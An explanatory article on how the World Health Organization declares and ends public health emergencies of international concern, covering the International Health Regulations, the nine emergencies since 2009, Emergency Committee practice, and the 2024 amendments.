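# How the World Health Organization declares international health emergencies over

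## What is an international health emergency, and what does declaring one change?

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal status that the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can give to an outbreak or other health event that endangers more than one country. WHO's Director-General declares a PHEIC, with advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts convened for that event, and also declares when it has ended. Since 2009, Directors-General Margaret Chan and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus have declared nine PHEICs and ended seven. As of early December 2026, two remain open: polio, declared in May 2014, and an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), declared in May 2026.

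The status comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), rules that bind 196 countries, known as States Parties. WHO's members adopted the current version in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak showed how little the older rules could do against a new disease, and have amended it three times since. The latest amendments took effect in September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 countries, according to WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*. The rest remain under earlier versions.

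Under the IHR, countries are to control the international spread of disease without unnecessary interference with travel and trade. These two aims are in tension, which is a large part of why it matters when an emergency ends. Ending it too early may leave people exposed, while the affected countries can keep losing visitors and business if it stays open too long.

### The three conditions

Article 1 of the IHR defines a PHEIC as an event that meets three conditions: it is extraordinary, it poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and it may require a coordinated international response. WHO reprinted the definition in *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

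"Extraordinary" is the loosest of them. Article 1 defines dozens of terms but not this one, and it sets no threshold of cases or deaths. It also defines "disease" broadly, as any medical condition that could seriously harm people, whatever its source. A chemical leak or a release of radiation could therefore qualify in principle, though all nine PHEICs so far have involved viruses.

The condition about international spread requires a risk to other states, so the disease need not have crossed a border yet. The condition about a coordinated response is even weaker, because a potential need is enough. Severity alone is not enough for a declaration. Geddes (2023), in *COVID-19 is no longer a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, pointed out that neither HIV/AIDS nor the current cholera pandemic, the seventh, has ever had the status. This may be partly because both were already decades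 old by 2005.

In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO argued one by one that the 2026 Ebola outbreak met the conditions for an emergency. By 16 May laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the DRC, alongside 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO called the event extraordinary mainly because the signs pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, unexplained deaths were clustering in several districts, and at least four health workers had died. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for Bundibugyo, the species of Ebola virus involved. As evidence of international spread, WHO cited two cases that Uganda had just confirmed in its capital, Kampala, in travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other. WHO covered the need for a coordinated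 response in a single sentence.

The suspicion was right. By 17 November 2026 the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). But most Ebola outbreaks are never declared international emergencies. WHO Africa's *Ongoing outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) lists the epidemic as the country's 17th since 1976. Only one of the earlier 16 became a PHEIC, though the status has existed only under the 2005 rules.

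Since September 2025 the IHR have also included a higher level of alert within the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency". It applies only to communicable diseases that are spreading widely, or probably will, within and between several states. Health systems must also be at or near capacity, and there must be substantial social or economic disruption and a need for rapid international action involving whole governments. Nobody has yet declared a pandemic emergency. In May 2026 Tedros decided that the Ebola epidemic was a PHEIC but did not meet this higher level.

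### The nine emergencies

For the two open emergencies, the lengths below run to 5 December 2026.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 15½ months |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Open | 12 years 7 months |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | Nearly 20 months |
| Zika and associated birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 9½ months |
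| Ebola, Kivu (eastern DRC) | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 months |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 3 years 3 months |
| Mpox, first declaration | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 9½ months |
| Mpox, second declaration | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Nearly 13 months |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), DRC | 17 May 2026 | Open | 6½ months |

The polio emergency, declared on 5 May 2014, has lasted longer than the other eight combined. Because of it, at least one PHEIC has been in effect every day since.

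On 10 August 2010, WHO (2010) announced the end of the H1N1 influenza pandemic, after a meeting at which the Emergency Committee had also discussed whether the PHEIC needed to continue. That date has since been used as the end of both the pandemic and the PHEIC.

### What a declaration sets in motion

The most direct consequence of declaring a PHEIC is that the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which advise countries on how to handle travellers, goods and the disease itself. They can range from no special measures to vaccination requirements, quarantine, exit screening at airports or refusing entry to people who may carry the infection. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. In 2026, the Director-General issued them five days after the declaration, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

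A declaration is also one of several events that allow WHO to share what a government has told it about a suspected outbreak with every other State Party. WHO normally keeps this information confidential while checking it. WHO can offer the affected country further help, including teams of experts on the ground. Under the amended rules, it must also coordinate the international response and work to remove barriers to getting vaccines, tests and medicines, which includes publishing assessments of who needs them and whether they can get them. Governments also agree to help one another, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources", which gives them considerable discretion.

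A declaration also draws attention, which is probably much of its purpose, although no article of the IHR covers it. Other bodies tie their own plans to the declaration. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat promotes the goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an international emergency, and its *Day Zero* (2026) treats 17 May 2026 as the start of the 100 days. The effect on funding is less clear. A declaration does not release any fixed sum under the IHR. During the Kivu epidemic in 2019, Tedros said that raising money would be the wrong reason to declare an emergency, which suggests that people expected donors to respond to one.

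### What it leaves to governments

Declaring a PHEIC gives WHO no power to compel anyone. The IHR define both temporary recommendations and standing recommendations, which last longer and need no PHEIC, as "non-binding advice". Article 3 affirms the sovereign right of states to make their own health laws. WHO acts as the secretariat of the IHR "without authority to compel action by countries", according to New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper.

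The IHR are binding law. For instance, a country must tell WHO about an event that might amount to a PHEIC within 24 hours of assessing it. That duty applies before any declaration and continues after a PHEIC ends. A declaration adds recommendations, which governments may decline to follow.

Border closures show how little WHO can do when a government disagrees. In its May 2026 statement, WHO urged countries outside the affected region not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, saying that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings. Article 43 still lets a government take stricter measures than WHO advises, provided that they rest on scientific evidence and restrict traffic no more than reasonable alternatives would. If a measure turns travellers away or delays them for more than 24 hours, the government must inform WHO and give its reasons within 48 hours, and must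 review the measure within three months. WHO can only ask the government to reconsider.

National emergency powers, such as the power to close schools or to speed up the approval of a vaccine, begin and end under national law, so they can end at a different time from WHO's emergency. The United States' public health emergency for H1N1 expired on 23 June 2010, nearly seven weeks before WHO declared the pandemic over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *H1N1 flu pandemic is over, World Health Organization announces*. Many other governments had started cancelling vaccine orders and closing telephone hotlines months before WHO's announcement, as Jordans (2010) reported in *WHO says swine flu pandemic is over*.

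### Three meanings of "over"

News reports tend not to distinguish between the end of an outbreak, the end of a pandemic, and the end of a PHEIC.

Declaring an outbreak over is a factual claim that transmission has stopped, usually in one place. For Ebola, health authorities wait 42 days without a new case, twice the 21 days for which they monitor someone who has been exposed. In November 2026, Kenya and Nigeria, which the DRC's epidemic had reached, were both partway through the 42 days. Uganda had seen no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). But the virus was still spreading fast in the DRC, so the PHEIC remained in effect, as Tedros confirmed on 18 November.

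A pandemic is defined by worldwide spread, and WHO has been inconsistent about announcing when one ends. For influenza in 2009, it had a scale of numbered phases. Chan declared the PHEIC in April and moved to phase 6, a full pandemic, only in June. The Daily Star's *World now at the start of influenza pandemic* (2009) reproduced the June statement. WHO had no such scale for COVID-19. Geddes wrote in 2023 that WHO does not officially declare the start or end of pandemics. That describes COVID-19 well enough, but Chan did declare the influenza pandemic over in 2010, fourteen months after the move to phase 6.

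Ending a PHEIC is a legal decision that the event no longer meets the definition in Article 1. That can happen while a disease is still killing people in large numbers. The COVID-19 pandemic, in the ordinary sense of the word, had not finished when Tedros ended the emergency on 5 May 2023. He said in the same speech that the virus had killed someone every three minutes during the previous week and remained a global health threat.

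In 2026, WHO declared the end of a cruise ship outbreak that had never been a PHEIC. On 2 May, the United Kingdom notified WHO of a cluster of severe respiratory illness aboard the Dutch-flagged MV Hondius. The cause was Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to pass between people. Thirteen people fell ill and three died. On 2 July, after the last exposed contact had finished quarantine and tested negative, Tedros told reporters that the outbreak was over.

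The 2026 cruise ship hantavirus outbreak was never declared a PHEIC, although The Star's *Hantavirus outbreak from cruise ship officially ends* (2026) said it had triggered "a global health alert". On 8 May, with eight cases known, WHO (2026) rated the public health risk as low. Nine days later, Tedros declared the Ebola emergency with ten confirmed cases, eight in the DRC and two in Uganda. The number of confirmed cases therefore cannot explain why the outbreaks were treated differently. WHO expected Ebola to spread further, because evidence in Ituri suggested many undetected infections, whereas Andes virus usually needs close and prolonged contact to pass from one person to another.

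A good deal of international coordination is possible without a PHEIC. Despite the low rating, WHO (2026) reported in its closing notice that contacts had been traced in 33 countries and territories and that 317 high-risk contacts had completed quarantine. Governments exchanged passenger details through ordinary IHR channels, and laboratories in Chile and Argentina supplied testing materials.

Even here, WHO used "over" in a narrow sense. It based the decision on 42 days of follow-up for every identified contact and on the absence of infections among people who had not been on the ship. The Ebola countdown also lasts 42 days, but it is counted differently. Two patients, one in South Africa and one in France, were still in hospital that day, and Andes virus continues to circulate among rodents in South America.

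## What do the rules require before an emergency can be declared over?

Five articles of the IHR govern the end of a PHEIC. Article 12 contains the test. Articles 48 and 49 set out what the Emergency Committee does and how the Director-General decides. Articles 15 and 17 cover temporary recommendations, which have their own timetable. The current wording comes from the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). The Assembly is the yearly meeting of WHO's member states and the organisation's highest decision-making body.

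### The steps to a decision

Article 12(5) requires the Director-General to consider four things before ending a PHEIC: information from the affected states, the advice of the Emergency Committee, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with traffic. Before declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must also consider a decision chart in Annex 2, which governments use to decide whether to report an event to WHO. The chart is not part of the decision to end a PHEIC, presumably because the event has already been reported by then.

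The Director-General must also consult the states where the emergency has occurred, but they have no veto. Before a declaration, the Director-General and the affected government have 48 hours to agree on whether the event is a PHEIC, and if they cannot, the Director-General decides after hearing the committee. Article 12(5) sets no such period for ending an emergency and does not require agreement. It also does not specify how the Director-General should consult during a pandemic, when nearly every State Party is affected.

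Then the Emergency Committee meets, by video if necessary. The Director-General convenes it, picks its members from a standing roster of experts, sets the agenda and supplies the information. Under Article 48, the committee gives its views on ending a PHEIC "at the request of the Director-General", so it has no formal power to raise the question itself. Affected governments must be invited to present their views, but they may not ask to postpone the meeting to do so. At the polio committee's meeting in October 2025, members heard updates on six countries, including Germany and Israel, and read a written one on Afghanistan, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025).

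The order of these steps is slightly circular. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice before concluding that an emergency has ended, but under Article 12(5) the Director-General consults the committee only after reaching that conclusion. In practice, one meeting can serve both purposes, as it did for COVID-19 in May 2023.

After the meeting the committee writes a short report, and the Director-General makes "the final determination". The Director-General must therefore hear the committee but need not follow it. No article sets a deadline for the decision. The polio committee met on 1 October 2025, and 40 days later, on 10 November, Tedros accepted its advice to continue the emergency.

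Finally, the Director-General must tell all States Parties that the emergency is over, who sat on the committee and what it advised, and then inform the public. It is less clear whether the Director-General must also release the evidence for ending the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, reads Article 49 as requiring the evidence behind both declarations and endings. The legal scholars Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, read the same clause as covering only the evidence for temporary recommendations. The grammar favours Phelan and Gostin, because "including the supporting evidence" comes directly after "any temporary recommendations". If they are right, a Director-General could lawfully end an emergency and publish only the committee's views.

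### An affected state's right to ask for an end

Under Article 49(7), a state where the event has occurred may propose ending the PHEIC, the temporary recommendations or both without waiting for the Director-General to act, and may argue for this before the committee. This right predates the 2024 amendments. These states have the most to gain from an ending because they are losing visitors and trade.

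This right is limited, though. Article 49 does not require the Director-General to call a meeting within any set time after receiving a proposal. States that the disease has not reached cannot make one, even if the emergency is costing them money. No state has a matching right to propose that an emergency continue. A poor country that still needs outside help can argue for this only during the consultations or when it presents its views.

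A government that believes the Director-General has misapplied the rules can also turn to the World Health Assembly. Under Article 56, disputes between WHO and a State Party over the meaning of the IHR go to the Assembly. It normally meets once a year, so a quick resolution is unlikely.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

Until September 2025, Article 12(5) did not explain what it meant for an emergency to have ended. If the Director-General, after consulting the affected state, considered that a PHEIC had ended, the Director-General was to take a decision under Article 49. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the old and new wording together. The main differences are these:

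| | Earlier text | Text in force since 19 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for an end | None | The event "no longer meets the relevant definition in Article 1" |
| Matters to consider | None listed | States' information, committee's advice, scientific evidence, assessment of risks |
| Whom to consult | The affected state | The affected state or states |
| Procedure | Article 49 | Article 49 |
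| What can end | A PHEIC | A PHEIC, including a pandemic emergency |

*Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a presentation Dolea gave as head of WHO's IHR secretariat, listed the lack of criteria for ending a PHEIC among the challenges that earlier reviews had identified. Without such criteria, the committees for COVID-19 and mpox looked at how much illness and death the disease was causing and how far it was spreading. In May 2023, before the amendment existed, the COVID-19 committee advised that the event no longer met the criteria for a PHEIC.

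The new wording mostly puts existing practice into law, and Phelan and Gostin describe it as a clarification. But it narrows the reasons a Director-General can give for ending an emergency. Under the earlier text, a Director-General could have ended one because the status was no longer useful, or because governments had stopped paying attention to it, without contradicting Article 12(5). Now the only permitted reason is that the event no longer meets the definition.

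The amendment does less to prevent an emergency from staying open too long. Article 12(5) begins with "If the Director-General … considers", and it sets no date for the Director-General to review whether the emergency is over. The question comes up again every three months because the temporary recommendations expire, and the Director-General must consult the committee again before renewing them.

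### How a disease can go on killing after the emergency ends

A PHEIC must meet all three conditions in Article 1, so the emergency is over as soon as any one of them is no longer met.

A disease that is still circulating and can still cross borders will usually remain a risk to other states. The need for a coordinated response only has to be potential, and it is hard to think of a serious infectious disease that would not meet that condition. If an outbreak stops completely, as with Ebola, the risk of spread ends and the decision is simple. The decision about a disease that is there to stay depends mostly on whether it is still "extraordinary", a word the rules do not define.

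Suppose a new virus kills 10,000 people a week in its first year and still does in its fourth. By then most people have some immunity, hospitals plan for the patients, and governments buy vaccines from their ordinary budgets. The virus crosses borders as freely as before. A committee could reasonably conclude that the event was extraordinary in the first year but not in the fourth. The Director-General must assess the risk to human health, so deaths count as evidence, but no number of deaths is enough by itself to keep an emergency open.

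Something like this happened with COVID-19, although deaths had also fallen a long way. When Tedros ended that emergency, WHO described the disease as "an established and ongoing health issue", which is close to the opposite of an extraordinary one. The committee also acknowledged that the virus might still evolve unpredictably, but did not treat this uncertainty as a reason to keep the emergency status.

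Polio, by contrast, has remained an emergency despite few cases. Between January and mid-September 2025, only Afghanistan and Pakistan reported wild polio, the naturally circulating form of the virus, with 28 cases between them. The committee still agreed unanimously that the spread of poliovirus, including strains descended from the live oral vaccine, was a PHEIC.

One way to reconcile these decisions is to compare each disease with its expected number of cases. Dolea takes "extraordinary" to mean unusual or unexpected, and notes that Chan's determination in 2014 concerned wild polio "in the context of polio eradication". If the expected number of cases is zero, 28 is a lot. By 2023, the expected number of COVID-19 cases was far above zero. This reading makes the decisions consistent, but they then depend heavily on who picks the baseline, and the IHR give no guidance on that. A critic could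 say that a disease may lose its emergency status simply because the world has got used to it. Polio has kept the status for twelve years, which suggests that time alone is not enough, at least where governments have committed to eradication.

The test also has no margin of safety. An event stops being a PHEIC at the same threshold at which it would have become one, and Article 12(5) does not require it to stay below that threshold for any length of time. WHO's polio recommendations set waiting periods for individual countries, but not for the emergency as a whole. A country usually counts as free of infection only about 13 months after its last case or positive sample, and then stays on a watch list for another 12 months. In 2024 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to develop an approach to risk assessment that would inform declarations of emergencies, but the request did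 not mention ending them.

### What lapses when the status ends

The date an emergency ends matters more since the amendments. Phelan and Gostin point out that WHO's new duty to help countries get vaccines, tests and medicines applies only during a PHEIC. Some of the promises governments made about sharing access also apply only during a PHEIC. A country still waiting for vaccines when the emergency ends loses the benefit of both.

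Access to these products is not one of the four matters listed in Article 12(5), though a Director-General could probably consider it as "other relevant information" or in deciding whether the event still needs a coordinated response. Article 17 explicitly requires the Director-General to consider whether products are available and accessible, along with the views of the affected states, the committee's advice, the evidence and whether less restrictive measures would work as well. But this requirement applies only when the Director-General issues, changes or ends recommendations to governments, not when ending the emergency itself.

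### Two time limits, neither of them on the emergency

A PHEIC has no expiry date. If nobody ends it, it continues. The time limits in Article 15 apply only to temporary recommendations.

Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless renewed, and each renewal lasts up to three months. The Director-General may end them early or extend them past the end of the emergency. Article 15 permits temporary recommendations after an emergency ends for the purpose of "preventing or promptly detecting its recurrence". Tedros issued some when he ended the first mpox emergency in May 2023, according to Dolea.

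The polio record suggests that an emergency can continue without current recommendations. The committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. Each meeting could support at most three months of recommendations, so the 44 earlier meetings could cover at most 132 of the 144 months from May 2014 to May 2026. Unless Chan or Tedros sometimes renewed them between meetings, the recommendations must have lapsed for about a year in total while the emergency continued.

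The longer limit, in Article 15(3), is stricter on paper. It bars temporary recommendations from continuing past the second World Health Assembly after the Director-General declares the PHEIC. Because the Assembly meets every May, the limit ranges from little more than one year for an emergency declared just before an Assembly to almost two years for one declared just after.

Chan declared the polio emergency on 5 May 2014, less than three weeks before that year's Assembly finished, so the 2014 session counted as the first and the 2015 session as the second. The 2015 session ended on 26 May, the date on the World Health Assembly's resolution *Poliomyelitis* (2015). For COVID-19, the Assembly of May 2020 was the first. The second ran from 24 May to 1 June 2021, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *World Health Assembly* (2021).

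| | Polio | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| PHEIC determined | 5 May 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Second Assembly closed | 26 May 2015 | 1 June 2021 |
| Time allowed for recommendations | Under 13 months | 16 months |
| Time past the limit | About 11 years by May 2026 | At least 23 months |

The H1N1 emergency also outlasted its second Assembly, in May 2010, but by less than three months. Tedros declared the current Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026, and the Assembly usually opens in the second half of May. If the 2026 session counts as the first, temporary recommendations for Ebola cannot continue beyond the May 2027 session.

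### Was it lawful to go past the limit?

WHO anticipated this problem before the 2015 Assembly, reporting that the polio committee would meet by the end of April to consider whether the temporary recommendations should continue beyond the Assembly or whether standing recommendations, which last longer, would be needed (WHO, 2015). Standing recommendations would have taken longer to arrange because the Director-General must first consult a separate expert body, the Review Committee (ASIL Insights, 2024).

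WHO kept using temporary recommendations and asked its member states to approve. In decision WHA68(9), the World Health Assembly endorsed continuing to manage the polio emergency through temporary recommendations and asked for a progress report the following year, according to a summary by the WHO Regional Office for Europe (2015). The Assembly did the same for COVID-19 in decision WHA74(15) on 31 May 2021, the day before the Article 15 limit took effect for that emergency. Dolea presents the polio decision as the way WHO addressed this limit, which means WHO's justification is that its member states agreed.

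There is a reasonable case for this. The Assembly adopted the IHR, and under the general law of treaties, what the parties later agree about applying a treaty counts towards its interpretation. The limit was probably meant to stop a Director-General from issuing emergency advice year after year without the member states having a say, and a decision by the Assembly gives them that say.

But Article 15(3) makes no exception for cases where the Assembly agrees. The IHR also have a proper procedure for changing the rules, which lets any state reject an amendment, and states can't reject a decision like WHA68(9) in the same way. The Assembly's members are also not quite the same as the parties to the IHR. When the amendments took effect, the IHR had 196 States Parties and WHO had 194 member states.

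Another weakness of the polio decision is that the Assembly endorsed it for an emergency about wild poliovirus. Six months later, in November 2015, Chan widened the emergency to include vaccine-derived strains, which now cause most of the cases. It is doubtful that the Assembly's endorsement covers recommendations about those strains. Treating the widening as a new determination would support those recommendations only until May 2017, when the second Assembly after it took place.

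Governments rewrote parts of Article 15 in 2024 but did not settle the matter. They kept the limit and added only the words "including a pandemic emergency". Perhaps they saw the limit as a default that the Assembly may lift case by case, which would support WHO's reading, but they may equally have preferred not to reopen the question. On balance, WHO's position seems defensible, though it depends much more on governments' consent than on the text.

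Temporary recommendations are not binding, but their validity can matter to travellers. Phelan and Gostin note that countries may demand health documents from international travellers only where the IHR provide for them, and that polio vaccination certificates rest on a recommendation. WHO currently advises the countries with wild polio, and some of those with vaccine-derived strains, to stop residents from leaving without proof of vaccination. If the recommendations expired in 2015, that requirement has a much weaker legal basis.

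Article 15 is poorly suited to a long emergency. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations when a PHEIC is occurring, but they cannot continue past the second Assembly, even if the PHEIC has not ended. The drafters seem not to have expected an emergency to last that long.

### How a pandemic emergency would end

A PHEIC must meet four further conditions to count as a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert. The event must involve, or carry a high risk of, wide international spread, overstretched health systems, and substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid and enhanced international action involving whole governments and whole societies.

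The Director-General would end a pandemic emergency in the same way as any PHEIC, through Articles 12(5) and 49. Article 12(5) requires that the event no longer meet the "relevant" definition. Every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC, but most PHEICs are not pandemic emergencies, so the higher level can end while the lower one continues. If hospitals could cope with a pandemic and were no longer at high risk of being overwhelmed, the pandemic emergency would be over, but the PHEIC would remain if the disease was still extraordinary and still spreading between countries.

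The higher level of emergency should usually end first because it has more conditions that can stop being met. The phrase "at high risk" can delay that ending, since a quiet month in the hospitals would not be enough if another wave seemed likely. The fourth condition has no such allowance. It is met only if the event requires enhanced action now, whereas an ordinary PHEIC need only potentially require a coordinated response.

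Downgrading a pandemic emergency to a PHEIC would change little in law. Phelan and Gostin observe that the amendments mention pandemic emergencies alongside PHEICs throughout but give them no separate powers. The change would mainly affect communication, since the Director-General could tell the public that the worst had passed without announcing that the emergency was over. Nobody has tested this yet. When the polio committee first considered polio under the amended rules, in October 2025, it unanimously found a PHEIC but no pandemic emergency.

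Article 15(3) counts the two Assemblies from the determination of the PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". One could argue from this wording that the count starts again if a Director-General raises a PHEIC to a pandemic emergency a year after declaring it, but the question remains unsettled.

### Which states the amendments do not bind

Amendments to the IHR automatically bind every State Party that does not reject them within a set period, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for all but 14 of the 196 States Parties.

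Eleven countries had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said they first had to complete domestic procedures, mostly parliamentary approval, and planned to withdraw their rejections afterwards. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have objected for political reasons, mainly concerns about sovereignty.

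The other three were Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia. Along with the Netherlands, they had rejected amendments adopted in 2022 that shortened the waiting period for later amendments. The longer period therefore still applied to them, and the 2024 amendments were due to take effect for them on 19 September 2026 unless they rejected those too.

The earlier Article 12(5), which sets no test for ending an emergency, remains in force for these countries. This makes little practical difference for an ordinary PHEIC, because the Director-General ends it for all countries at once. It would matter more for a pandemic emergency, which their version of the IHR does not include. If Tedros declared one, the United States would legally be dealing with an ordinary PHEIC, and nothing would change for it when the pandemic emergency ended.

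## Who decides that an emergency is over, the experts or the Director-General?

The Director-General decides, and the Emergency Committee only advises. Yet all seven emergencies that have ended did so with the committee's agreement, and no Director-General appears to have prolonged one against its advice. The experts may therefore hold more power than the IHR give them. But the Director-General picks the members, sets the agenda and chooses when they meet, so open disagreement is probably rare.

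### Who sits on a committee

Under Article 48, the Director-General must choose the committee's members for their expertise, with "due regard" to geographical balance, and a state where the event arises should nominate at least one of them. The Director-General also decides how long members serve and can appoint technical advisers. The committee elects its own chair.

Dolea lists the people who served on three of the committees. The mpox committee of 2022 and 2023 had 16 members and eight advisers, the COVID-19 committee had 18 members and 12 advisers, and the polio committee had 11 members and one adviser. The polio committee included experts from Afghanistan and Pakistan, the two countries where wild polio still circulates. Its chair, Helen Rees of South Africa, and three of its other members also sat on the COVID-19 committee, so the pool of people who do this work is fairly small.

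Emergency Committee members are mostly doctors and scientists. Mullen, Potter and colleagues noted in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020) that no committee up to early 2020 had included an expert in global health law. This is a gap, because members have to apply a legal definition as well as judge the course of a disease.

### Secret members during the 2009 influenza pandemic

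WHO kept the names of the first committee secret throughout the H1N1 emergency, arguing that this shielded members from outside pressure. The secrecy soon looked suspicious because several governments had contracts to buy vaccine that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, so drug companies stood to gain from the committee's advice. In June 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier influenza guidance had also done paid work for makers of influenza drugs. The same month, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly criticised WHO for a lack of openness.

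WHO published the names on 10 August 2010, the day Chan declared the pandemic over. Five members and one adviser had declared interests, but WHO had not considered any of these serious enough to exclude them.

A Review Committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, reported to the World Health Assembly in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and said that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it faulted WHO for dealing too slowly with possible conflicts of interest, which had left people to guess at the Emergency Committee's ties to industry.

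WHO now publishes the members' names and, according to Dolea, checks for conflicts of interest before each meeting. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, found that committee statements did not regularly cover ethics rules and declarations of interest until COVID-19, about a decade after the controversy.

### How members reach a view and what they publish

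Members usually meet by video for one afternoon. The first mpox meeting lasted five hours and the second, at which they could not agree, lasted seven.

The IHR do not specify whether the committee should vote or seek consensus. Mark Eccleston-Turner and Clare Wenham raised this problem in their book *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2021), and Hemmat and colleagues found that it was still unclear how committees take votes or settle disagreements. After the outbreak of COVID-19, another Review Committee recommended that WHO stop expecting consensus and record dissenting views. According to Dolea, WHO now reports those views without naming the people who hold them.

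The published statements have also become much longer. Hemmat and colleagues counted 217 words in the first one, for H1N1 in April 2009, and about 3,500 in a polio statement from 2023. The average rose from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards.

### The split over mpox in July 2022

In June 2022 the mpox committee advised against declaring an emergency, and Tedros agreed, according to the *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) from PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas. When the committee met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one, Tedros told reporters (Reuters, *WHO's Tedros acted as tie-breaker to break disagreement over Monkeypox designation*, 2022). He declared the emergency on 23 July.

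Tedros said that the virus had spread rapidly around the world through new modes of transmission "about which we understand too little", and that the outbreak met the IHR criteria, according to DW's *Monkeypox* (2022). By then, countries had reported more than 16,000 cases, up from about 3,000 when the committee met in June.

Tedros went against nine of fifteen experts when he declared monkeypox an international emergency, as the IHR allowed him to do, so "tie-breaker" is a generous description of his role. WHO recorded only that the members "did not reach a consensus" on their advice, so formally he had no advice to reject. *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*, a news report reposted by the European HIV patients' group EATG, carries a correction withdrawing the word "rejected" from its headline. Hemmat and colleagues nevertheless count the decision as the first time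 a Director-General overruled a committee on a declaration.

Tedros had acted differently in January 2020. The COVID-19 committee was almost equally divided on 23 January, according to Mullen and colleagues, but it still gave a collective answer that it was too early to declare an emergency. Tedros accepted this and reconvened the members a week later, when they advised a declaration. In 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox despite a clearer majority against it. One difference is that the mpox committee gave no collective answer. Tedros may also have been less willing to wait after COVID-19.

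Wenham, a scholar of global health policy, criticised the committee rather than Tedros. In a news report that EATG reposted, she said that mpox had clearly met the legal criteria and that the committee's failure to agree showed how inconsistently the process worked. She said governments "need to trust that the process is the same each time". Tedros said the episode showed that the tool "needs to be sharpened", according to Infection Control Today's *Without consensus WHO declares monkeypox global health emergency*.

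By October the committee had come to agree with the Director-General. PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022) records a "consensus view" that mpox still met the criteria. The members may have changed their minds about the disease, or they may have found it easier to continue an emergency than to start one. If the second explanation is right, a committee's advice depends partly on what the Director-General has already decided, which would make emergencies harder to end.

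### "No added benefit" in April 2019

In April 2019 the committee on the Kivu Ebola epidemic advised against a declaration because it saw "no added benefit" in one, although benefit is not among the three conditions in Article 1. It advised against one again in June, after cases had reached Uganda. It called the outbreak extraordinary and acknowledged that the disease had spread internationally, but thought formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response. Tedros followed the advice both times.

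Members were probably worried about doing harm. Mullen and colleagues observed that recent committees had seemed reluctant to recommend declarations because governments might respond with bans on trade and travel. The worry is reasonable because such bans can slow the arrival of staff and supplies, and Article 12 tells the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic. But that risk is one of several considerations for the Director-General, not a fourth condition for the committee to apply. Mullen and colleagues argue that committees should stick to the technical evidence on the three conditions, and that WHO should deal with unjustified travel bans separately.

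Tedros declared the Ebola emergency on 17 July 2019, on the committee's advice, after a case appeared in Goma, a major city on the Rwandan border. By then about 2,500 people had fallen ill and 1,700 had died (Eccleston-Turner, *Ebola epidemic officially declared a global health emergency*). In *Long past time WHO takes crucial step in declaring Ebola an emergency*, Gostin (2019) welcomed the decision but argued that the outbreak had met the legal criteria for many months, because they require only a risk of international spread.

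A committee that considers usefulness when declaring an emergency can do the same when deciding whether to end one. It might advise ending the emergency because the status no longer helps, or continuing it because the status keeps people interested. Hemmat and colleagues found the second argument in the record of the COVID-19 committee's fourteenth meeting, in January 2023, when members wanted to keep the emergency going partly to "maintain global attention to COVID-19".

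### Declaring first and asking afterwards in May 2026

Tedros declared the current Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026, after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. The committee first met on 19 May and agreed with him. Temporary recommendations followed on 22 May. In remarks that WHO (2026) published on 20 May, Tedros said that he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee, and that the situation had needed urgent action.

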